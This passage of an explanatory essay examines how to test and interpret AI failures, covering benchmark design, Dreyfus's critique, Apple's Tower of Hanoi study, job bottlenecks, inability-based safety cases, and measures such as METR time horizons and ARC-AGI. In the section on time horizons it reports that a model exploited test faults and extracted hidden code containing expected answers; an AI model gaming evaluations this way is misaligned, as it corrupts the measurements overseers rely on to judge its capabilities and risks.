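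| Threshold | What counts as success, and how often it must happen | Everything in its place within twice the resident's own time and nothing broken, in at least 95% of loads |
| Number of trials | How many attempts, counting all of them | Ten loads in each kitchen, 200 in total |
| Judge | Who decides, and by what rules | Someone outside the company, using rules published beforehand |

The conditions should include a budget. For tasks done at a computer, Cotra suggests letting the AI spend about what it would cost to hire a person for the same work. Without such a limit, two testers may report on the same model after one has spent a few cents and the other thousands of dollars.

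The threshold should also specify how to count refusals. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on one index when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions Fable 5 refused. When testers counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's standing dropped significantly. Either rule is defensible, but the tester has to choose one before seeing the results.

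Many benchmarks now use an AI model as the judge because it is cheap and fast. Claude Opus 4.6 graded Claude Mythos Preview on Humanity's Last Exam, where most answers are short and a grader has little room for favouritism. Judging whether a dishwasher was unloaded correctly leaves more to decide, such as whether a bowl on the wrong shelf counts as put away. The resident should probably decide that, since they will have to find the bowl later.

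## What does a failure show about a limit?

People who say that AI can't do a task usually want to draw a conclusion from it. The common conclusions are that this kind of machine will never do the task, that general intelligence is far off, that some job is safe from automation, and that a system is safe to release. Each argument also depends on other premises, so even an accurate list of failures can lead to a bad conclusion if those premises are false.

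### "This kind of machine can never do it"

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known argument of this type in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), he argued that symbolic AI would fail because skilled performance depends on know-how that comes from having a body and dealing with particular situations, and rules can't capture that know-how. The argument also needs the premise that a program can have only as much skill as its programmers can put into rules.

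*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) attributes to Dreyfus the idea that skill is a continuous coupling of body and world. For example, if a wet glass starts to slip as someone takes it out of the dishwasher, they grip it harder. That changes what they feel, which changes how hard they grip next. The paper argues that no number of if-then rules could capture this coupling, because rules come in separate steps while the quantities involved vary smoothly and affect one another.

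The sociologist Harry Collins explained it differently. He thought the physics of riding a bicycle is fully explicable, but people can't compute fast enough to ride by it. If he is right, the obstacle is human speed, which doesn't limit computers. Computers also handle smoothly changing quantities by taking very small steps, as physics simulators do.

The premise about computers turned out to be false. A neural network runs on rules for multiplying and adding numbers, none of which is about gripping a glass. The network learns the skill from examples, so nobody has to put it into words.

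A machine can also do a task without having the human skill. According to *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), Dreyfus doubted that computers would beat chess champions or handle ambiguity. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by searching enormous numbers of positions, which no human player does. Even a correct account of how people do a task is therefore weak evidence that a machine can't do it another way.

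Dreyfus's defenders can reply that he was attacking only one kind of machine. Early on, he cited the mathematician Claude Shannon's remark, reproduced in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018), that pattern recognition and translation "may require a different type of computer than any we have today". This defence is partial because, according to the same paper, his criticism also covered the perceptron, an early neural network. But his narrower claim about rules has held up, since engineers did not get machines to translate fluently or fold shirts in unfamiliar houses by writing better rules for those tasks.

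*The Metaphysics We Train* argues that people should now ask what a machine is doing when it succeeds at a task. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) offers one answer, arguing that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it. Roughly, this means that a model represents certain rules only implicitly, but those rules still cause its behaviour. The debate matters for understanding AI, but it does little to help predict which tasks AI will fail at.

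### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used experiments, rather than philosophy, to suggest in *The Illusion of Thinking* that current AI might face a fundamental barrier. They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that they could make steadily harder.

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks along the way. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never sit on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The researchers analysed 25 attempts per model for each number of disks, and a simulator checked every move.

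The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. As they approached that size, they began to write out less reasoning, although most had plenty of their token budget left. Giving them the solution procedure, so that they only had to carry it out, made hardly any difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

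Within days, Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus mostly wrote, that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. The test counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure, so a model that correctly answered "impossible" would have scored zero. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticized the use of unsolvable puzzles.

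Lawsen's other main objection was that the full answers were too long for the models' token budget. At roughly ten tokens per move, a budget of 64,000 tokens runs out at 12 or 13 disks, however well a model understands the puzzle. Lawsen therefore asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks. The models were very accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, whereas writing out all 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000.

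These objections don't explain the whole result. Lawsen acknowledged having run too few trials to support strong conclusions, and conceded that the models failed well before they reached the token limit. The comment suggests that the models cut their answers short anyway, and quotes one output that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and the towers of more than 12 disks, and the models' accuracy still collapsed. With eight disks, the models typically made their first wrong move at about the 40th of 255, long before they ran out of room for their output. Most also failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

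Random slips adding up over many moves don't explain the results well either. If every move had the same chance of error and the first mistake came after about 40 moves on average, a model would complete the 31 moves of a five-disk puzzle a little less than half the time. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five disks. Its moves apparently became less reliable as the puzzle grew, even though each move follows the same simple procedure.

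So Apple's researchers had found a real weakness in the models of early 2025. But an AI agent that can write and run a program could solve the puzzle easily. Shojaee and colleagues deliberately ruled out tools. They compared this to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, because the teacher already has the answer and wants to know what the students understand. That is a reasonable way to study how a model reasons, but anyone listing tasks AI can't do would have to mention that the models had no tools.

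The claim that this weakness is a fundamental barrier is harder to defend. The researchers tested only a handful of models from one short period. They themselves suggested that the models may have failed at River Crossing because they had seen few large versions of the puzzle, which are probably rare on the web. If so, more examples should help.

### "General intelligence is therefore far off"

This conclusion follows from the failure only if the task depends on an ability that general intelligence requires, AI fails because it lacks that ability rather than because of some incidental obstacle, and developers will need a long time to supply the ability.

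Many failures don't meet the second condition. Physical Intelligence didn't attempt Holson's dress shirt task because its robot's gripper was too wide for the sleeve. A person in oven gloves would have the same trouble, however intelligent they were.

The Epoch AI researcher's newsletter article is a better example for the sceptic, because the agent would probably need many of the same forty comments on the next article unless someone wrote them down for it. A person who couldn't learn from experience would struggle in almost any job, so this inability is much better evidence of how general a system's intelligence is than a wide gripper is.

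There are two ways to tell these cases apart. One is to remove the suspected obstacle, for example by giving the robot a better hand or the agent a way to pay, and see whether the system still fails. The other is to look for the same failure in tasks that have little else in common. If an agent forgets corrections when it writes articles, keeps accounts and plans weddings, the problem is unlikely to be specific to any one of those tasks.

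A follower of Dreyfus would object that people understand glasses and cupboards because they have handled them, so a system that has never held anything lacks the basis of intelligence and not just a pair of hands. Language models weaken this argument, because they hold long conversations and have helped to prove famous theorems without ever handling anything. A sceptic can still define general intelligence to include physical work, in which case clumsy robots do show that AI hasn't reached it. But that definition gives no reason to think that AI will be slow to master work done at a computer.

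Even when a failure reveals that AI systems lack a general ability, it doesn't show how long developers will take to build it. If twenty failures all come from an inability to learn on the job, a single advance could remove most of them, much as better reasoning brought several mathematical milestones within reach together. If each failure had a separate cause, each would reveal less, but developers might need longer to fix them all. The sceptic therefore needs evidence about the pace of research on the missing ability, which a task list doesn't contain.

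### "The job is therefore safe"

Levy and Murnane (2004) gave a famous example of this reasoning in *The new division of labor*. They observed that a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to take in a mass of sights and sounds, and thought it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules that would let a computer do the same. They expected computers to take over work that people could reduce to rules, and expected growth in jobs that involve extensive problem solving and communication with other people.

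Their reasoning about the turn resembles Dreyfus's and failed for the same reason. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell, and economists used his idea to judge which jobs computers would not take over. The MIT economist David Autor wrote in 2014 that computer scientists were trying to overcome this problem by building machines that learn from human examples. Waymo's driverless taxis now make such turns routinely.

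Truck drivers have not disappeared, though, and Waymo's fleet is far too small to have replaced many of the country's drivers. Levy and Murnane were wrong about the task, but most driving jobs have survived the 22 years since their book for other reasons, such as the cost and time needed to build and approve driverless vehicles. A list of what AI can do is therefore a poor guide to which jobs will disappear and which will survive.

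The best argument that jobs are safe is that the part of a job AI can't do becomes a bottleneck. This argument doesn't require any task to be impossible forever. If AI takes over a share f of the working time and does that work instantly, a worker still needs 1 − f of the old time to produce the same output. Output per worker can therefore rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f).

| Share of working time AI takes over | Largest possible rise in output per worker | Workers needed if demand doubles |
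|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | All of them |
| 90% | 10 times | 20% |
| 99% | 100 times | 2% |

When AI does 90% of a job, the 10% left to people limits output per worker, so making the AI faster doesn't help. Checking the AI's work lowers that limit. If a job used to take 100 hours and now takes ten hours of human work plus ten hours of checking, output per worker rises fivefold instead of tenfold. Autor criticized journalists and experts for overlooking a related effect, that machines often make the people who work with them more valuable.

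But a bottleneck can preserve a job without keeping everyone who does it employed. Suppose ten accountants together prepare 1,000 tax returns a year, and AI takes over the tasks that fill 90% of their time. Each accountant can now prepare 1,000 returns, so if the number of clients stays the same, the firm needs only one accountant. All ten keep their jobs only if clients want ten times as many returns. That seems unlikely for tax, though demand might grow that much for software or medical advice that many people can't currently afford.

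An employer may also avoid the bottleneck. For example, a customer might accept a report without the interviews that only a person could have done. A task list can help show only that AI can't do part of a job. To argue that the job is safe, someone also has to show that the employer can't drop that part or give it to someone else, and that demand will grow enough to keep the present workers busy.

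### "The system is therefore safe to release"

AI developers have used failures to justify decisions about which systems to release. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) explain that the simplest kind of safety case for AI is an inability argument, which concludes that a system couldn't cause a certain serious harm even without safeguards. They wrote that developers were relying largely on such arguments at the time, explicitly or implicitly.

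Testers can't let a system attempt real harm, so they give it proxy tasks. They describe who might use the system to cause harm and how, then choose tasks that test the skills this would take and measure how well the system does. They reason that a system able to help cause the harm could also do the proxy tasks, so a system that fails the tasks can't help cause the harm.

A proxy task works only if the harm requires the skill that the task tests. A robot that can't pick up a plate can't unload a dishwasher, so picking up a plate is a good proxy for unloading one. Table tennis would be a bad proxy, since a robot could fail at it and still be able to unload a dishwasher.

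*Safety Cases* (2024) breaks the argument into steps. The table pairs the main ones with an example of how each could fail.

| What the developer must show | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|
| Testers have found the main ways the system could cause serious harm | A user thinks of another way |
| A system that fails the proxy tasks can't cause the harm | The harm doesn't require the skill tested |
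| The system fails even after developers train it to do the proxy tasks | They tested only the version meant for release |
| That training reliably brings out what the system can do | Better training would have produced a success |
| The system will still be unable to do the tasks throughout its use | Users later give it better tools |

A system that fails at a task 100 times out of 100 could also, by the rule of three, still have a true success rate of 3%. At that rate, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A 3% success rate makes a household robot nearly useless, but it could be far too high for a serious harm that needs only one success. Safety testers therefore need much stronger evidence of failure than quiz writers do.

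Passing the proxy tasks doesn't show that a system is dangerous. Developers usually pick proxies that are easier than causing the actual harm, so a system may pass them all and still be unable to cause it. Once a system passes, the developer can no longer use the proxies to argue that it is safe, but still lacks good evidence that it is dangerous.

This is roughly what happened in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, although it hadn't determined that the model needed them. Its policy required these safeguards for any model it had not shown to be far enough below a danger threshold. Two months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) announced a similar precaution for biological and chemical risks, although OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that the system had crossed its threshold. OpenAI also acknowledged that its tests gave only a lower bound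 on the system's abilities, because better elicitation might bring out more. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards that year because they couldn't rule out that their models had crossed such thresholds.

By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) was describing a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could "no longer make a strong argument that risks are low", but these tests were not enough to show that the risks were high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models come out before such studies finish. In March, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described the first general-purpose model the company had released with safeguards for high capability in cybersecurity.

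*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had predicted this change. Early safety cases would rely on a system's inability to cause unacceptable harm, and later ones on the argument that it would not do so despite its dangerous capabilities. A developer that makes the later argument has to show that its safeguards work, so a list of things the system can't do is much less useful.

Developers still cite what a model cannot do as evidence that it falls below higher risk thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having crossed a lower threshold for chemical and biological risks but not a higher one, partly because of weaknesses that limit how well it can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic also judged that the model "remains far from substituting for" the company's own research scientists and engineers.

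Such reasoning can go wrong. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier argument by Anthropic that its models posed very little risk by automating research. The main premise was that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of Anthropic's entry-level researchers. According to METR, the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, among other things, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. The model may well have been as limited as Anthropic believed, but the opinions of 16 staff were weak evidence for it.

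### When a failure is strong evidence

A failure is better evidence of a limit if it happens repeatedly, which rules out bad luck, and if the testers tried hard to get a success, which rules out a poor test. The evidence is also better if the failure persists across several generations of models that differ in method as well as size, because ten versions of one approach may all have the same flaw. In computer vision, a long run of failures ended when the method changed.

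A failure's cause, when known, is the most useful evidence about a limit, because it indicates what would have to change. If a model fails because it runs out of tokens, for example, it needs a larger token budget. When a theorem rules out success, as with the questions Turing showed a digital computer can't answer, no change to hardware or training will help.

| Failure | Repeated | Well elicited | Steady across generations | Cause |
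|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting what every other computer will do | Yes, by proof | Yes, by proof | Yes, by proof | A theorem |
| Never making false statements | Yes | Partly | Yes, so far | Partly known: training can reward guessing |
| Tower of Hanoi with ten disks and no tools | Yes | Partly | Apple tested one generation | Disputed |
| Reading clock faces reliably | Yes | Partly | No, scores have risen | Unclear |
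| Unloading any dishwasher | No published trials | Unclear | Yes, so far | Disputed |

Only the failure in the top row is certain to be permanent. Among the others, false statements seem the most likely to last, although developers could change part of the known cause. Anyone planning to use AI in 2027 should still expect it to get some facts wrong, but it would be unwise to design anything on the assumption that it can't read a clock.

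## Are there better measures than a list?

A list gives results only for the tasks on it, so readers have to guess about everything else. The main alternatives measure something more general, such as an ability or the length of task that AI can handle, and use it to estimate how AI would do on tasks it hasn't been tested on. METR's time horizons have been the most useful for forecasting, but mainly for software. Nobody can yet use any of these measures to predict whether a robot could unload a household's dishwasher.

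### Scales with five levels

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, rates AI on nine scales with five levels each. Two of the scales, manipulation and robotic intelligence, cover physical work, which most measures of AI leave out. For each scale, a group of researchers reviewed existing tests and example systems, described each level, and judged which description best fitted current AI.

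On the problem-solving scale, level 1 covers clearly specified problems like those in standard exams, level 2 covers problems stated in a field's technical terms, and level 3 covers problems described in everyday words. At level 4 a system has to notice for itself what needs solving in a complex social setting, and at level 5 it has to deal with messy real problems that span several fields. The OECD put specialized planning programs at level 2. It gave language models a split rating because they could accept problems in everyday language, as level 3 requires, but the problems they could handle were closer to level 1.

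The ratings treat ChatGPT 4o as a current system, so they probably date from 2024 or early 2025, and the mathematical results of 2026 have made them outdated. But new ratings might rise less than expected, because the levels depend more on how messy a problem is than on how hard it is. The Riemann hypothesis is stated in conventional mathematical terms, so on a literal reading of the levels, proving it would be a level 2 achievement.

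A system needs a body to get full marks on the OECD's scale for social interaction. One of the level 4 tasks, for example, is attracting a waiter's attention. The OECD put both ChatGPT 4o and Sony's robot dog Aibo at level 2, ChatGPT because it was better at solving social problems and Aibo because it had a body and a basic identity. Two systems at the same level can therefore fail at different tasks. The levels may help a government that wants a broad picture of AI, but they are too coarse to predict how a system will do on a particular new task.

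### One score for general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of ten abilities from a theory that psychologists developed by analysing a century of human test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and the total is the AGI score.

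| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The separate scores are more informative than the total. Both models scored zero on storing long-term memories, which fits the complaint that agents don't learn on the job.

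The total hides this weakness because it combines scores for different abilities. A system that got zero for storing memories and full marks for everything else would score 90%, even though it couldn't remember on Tuesday what its boss said on Monday. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, but other scoring rules are possible. If storing memories counted for 20% and the other nine abilities split the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 51%. If the scores were multiplied instead of added, both models would get zero.

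The size of a gain is also hard to interpret. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal units like those on a thermometer. A higher score usually means a better system, but the 30 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may not represent the same improvement as the next 30. Anyone who extends a line through the two scores to predict when AI will reach 100% is assuming that equal gains in points represent equal improvements.

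The score also has a ceiling. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, which goes up to calculus, so a model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher on it. That is reasonable when the standard is a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out movement and touch, so a system with 100% might be unable to pick up a fork. They also warn that the score doesn't directly predict automation.

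The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has a similar problem with totals, because a programmer who chooses the model with the higher total can end up with the weaker one for programming. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra came first overall with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 had 167 and Astra 164.

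A high total doesn't guarantee good work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

### Matching abilities to tasks

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that rates how much of each ability a task demands, estimates how much of it a system has, and predicts success from the match. The paper compares this to knowing, without watching the jump, that a high jumper whose limit is two metres will fail at three. Of the alternatives to a list, capability profiles are the most directly aimed at untried tasks.

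The researchers started with 18 mental abilities, such as planning and working memory, and wrote a scale from 0 to 5 for how much a question demands of each. Two AI models used the scales to rate nearly 20,000 questions from existing benchmarks. The researchers dropped two abilities because the models' ratings didn't agree well enough. They merged the other 16 into eight groups because many nearly always occurred together and the researchers couldn't separate them in the data.

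Six AI systems then answered the questions, and a statistical model estimated each system's abilities from its right and wrong answers. The model uses the margin, which is the system's ability minus the question's demand. Suppose a question requires two abilities, and a system's margin is +1 on the first and −1 on the second. If strengths fully made up for weaknesses, the margins would cancel out and, with a neutral baseline, the system would have a 50% chance of success. If only the lower margin mattered, the chance would be 27%. Prunty and colleagues use a rule between these extremes, which gives 39%.

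To test the method, the researchers simulated 20 artificial systems with known abilities, generated answers for them, and checked whether the model could recover the abilities from the answers. It did this well, with correlations of 0.92 for the pattern of strengths and weaknesses and 0.98 for overall level. But the researchers used the same formula to generate the answers and to interpret them, so the test shows only that the method works if the formula is right. They acknowledge that they haven't checked whether real systems follow it.

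The six real systems had similar profiles. On average they were best at factual knowledge and worst at keeping track of objects out of sight. This resembles Moravec's paradox, although the questions came mainly from text benchmarks and no system had to handle an object.

For the other half of the match, 410 employees chose the five most important activities in their jobs and divided 100 points among the abilities each activity needs. The points show which abilities matter, but not how much of each the work requires. Planning is important for arranging both a lunch and a wedding, but a wedding takes far more of it. The resulting scores can therefore rank systems for an activity, but they aren't probabilities of success.

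They also didn't distinguish the activities well. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18, from coding to building rapport. A manager could learn from this which of the six systems to try, but not which tasks it would fail at.

Prunty and colleagues suggest rating workplace tasks on the same 0 to 5 scales as the benchmark questions, which would allow real predictions. But the ratings would describe what a task demands of a person, and a machine might do it another way, as Deep Blue did in chess. The only way to find out how much this matters is to predict how AI systems will do on many new tasks and then test them.

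### Time horizons

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people to complete. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%.

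In the basic version, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. A better agent has a higher α, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

By November 2026 the longest horizon for a public model was up to 27 hours, on METR's new and harder set of tasks. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which would multiply horizons by ten in a year. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, and METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

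A stricter success rate gives a shorter horizon. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever tasks get twice as long. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would then have odds of four to one, or 80%, on tasks a quarter as long, just under seven hours. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about 16 minutes. The odds may actually fall at a different rate, but 50% is a low standard for anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% ones, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short. A few broken tasks could also distort the result.

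Unlike a list, a time horizon gives an estimate for tasks nobody has tried, but only on average. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone with a new two-hour task therefore couldn't tell from the horizon whether GPT-5 would always, sometimes or never succeed at it.

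The horizons are also less precise than they look. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems from before the November update. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take about two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

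The speed of growth seems more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If those figures were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

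Cheating can also distort a horizon. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test, and in one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts.

Even with these faults, time horizons have been useful for forecasting because they put many tasks on a common scale. Cotra used the trend to make her January forecast of 24 hours. In March, she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she now thought this was much too low, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The November figure came close to her January forecast.

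METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so the trend is much less informative about other kinds of work. A person can unload a dishwasher in a few minutes, so the length of the job isn't what makes it hard for a robot. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons for other fields, including self-driving and using a computer's screen and mouse. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons varied a lot between fields, and it notes that many of these data are weaker.

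The time a task takes is a poor predictor of its difficulty in some office work too. In the MIT study of office tasks, the success rate fell so slowly as tasks got longer that a three-percentage-point error in that rate would change the 50% horizon almost threefold.

Real work can be much harder for AI than METR's tasks of the same length. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks with time horizons estimated from models' scores on Epoch's index. The estimated horizons at an 80% success rate were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured. The exact ratio is doubtful because Naam extrapolated METR's results instead of using horizons METR had measured, but the agents' low success rate on OpenAI's four- to eight-hour tasks supports the claim that the real work was harder.

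METR has begun testing work that depends more on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this work, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. AI is evidently improving here too, but it is hard to tell how fast without a common unit.

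### When nobody can add to the list

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, has proposed a measure based on whether people can still add new items to the list, however many old ones AI has mastered. In his view, general intelligence will have arrived when people can no longer come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

Chollet's benchmarks apply this idea. In the first two versions, the solver has to work out the rule behind a visual pattern from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, instead puts an agent in a small interactive world without telling it the rules or the goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results of this year's competition, which were released on 4 December. The other scores are for OpenAI's models.

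| Test | Score | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | Best competition entry, up from 24.03% a year earlier |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 72.56% | Best competition entry |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra with the standard scaffold |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's scaffold |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | GPT-6.2 Astra with a special scaffold |

Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the two scores for GPT-6 Astra differ by 37 points although the model is the same. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard scaffold lets a model carry forward notes it selects. By either score, AI had made remarkable progress, and a model got nearly everything right on ARC-AGI-3 only about six months after the benchmark's release.

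Gary Marcus called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but denied that it proved AI had reached general intelligence. He expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Chollet's criterion supports him, at least if physical tasks count, because unloading a dishwasher is easy for people and still hard for robots. Its support is less clear if only tasks on a screen count, because older examples such as reading a clock face may be out of date.

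An advantage of the criterion is that replacing a beaten test doesn't move the goalposts, since the method is to keep searching for new tasks. One good example is enough to show that general intelligence hasn't arrived. The weakness is that failed searches, however many, can't prove that it has, because the people searching may have overlooked a task, as they often overlook parts of their own jobs. The criterion also doesn't measure how far away general intelligence is, so it is of little use for forecasting.

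### Choosing a measure

The table compares the five measures. Only the OECD's routinely covers physical work.

| Measure | What it measures | Physical tasks | Use for forecasting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD indicators | Nine broad abilities, on five levels | Yes | Slight, because the levels are broad | Systems at the same level can do very different things |
| AGI score | Ten mental abilities, compared with a well-educated adult | No | Slight, because its units may not be equal | A good total can hide a missing ability |
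| Capability profiles | The match between a system's abilities and a task's demands | No | Promising for untried tasks | Nobody has checked the predictions against real work |
| Time horizons | The length of task AI completes half the time | Very few | The best so far, for software | Results vary widely between tasks of the same length |
| Chollet's criterion | Whether people can still find tasks that are easy for them and hard for AI | Not in ARC-AGI | Little | A failed search proves nothing |

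Time horizons are the best starting point for estimating when agents will manage a month-long programming project. Epoch's robotics stages are more useful than any measure in the table for estimating when a robot will put away cutlery, because Rivière and Denain rate each physical task separately, but the stages are still a list of tasks.
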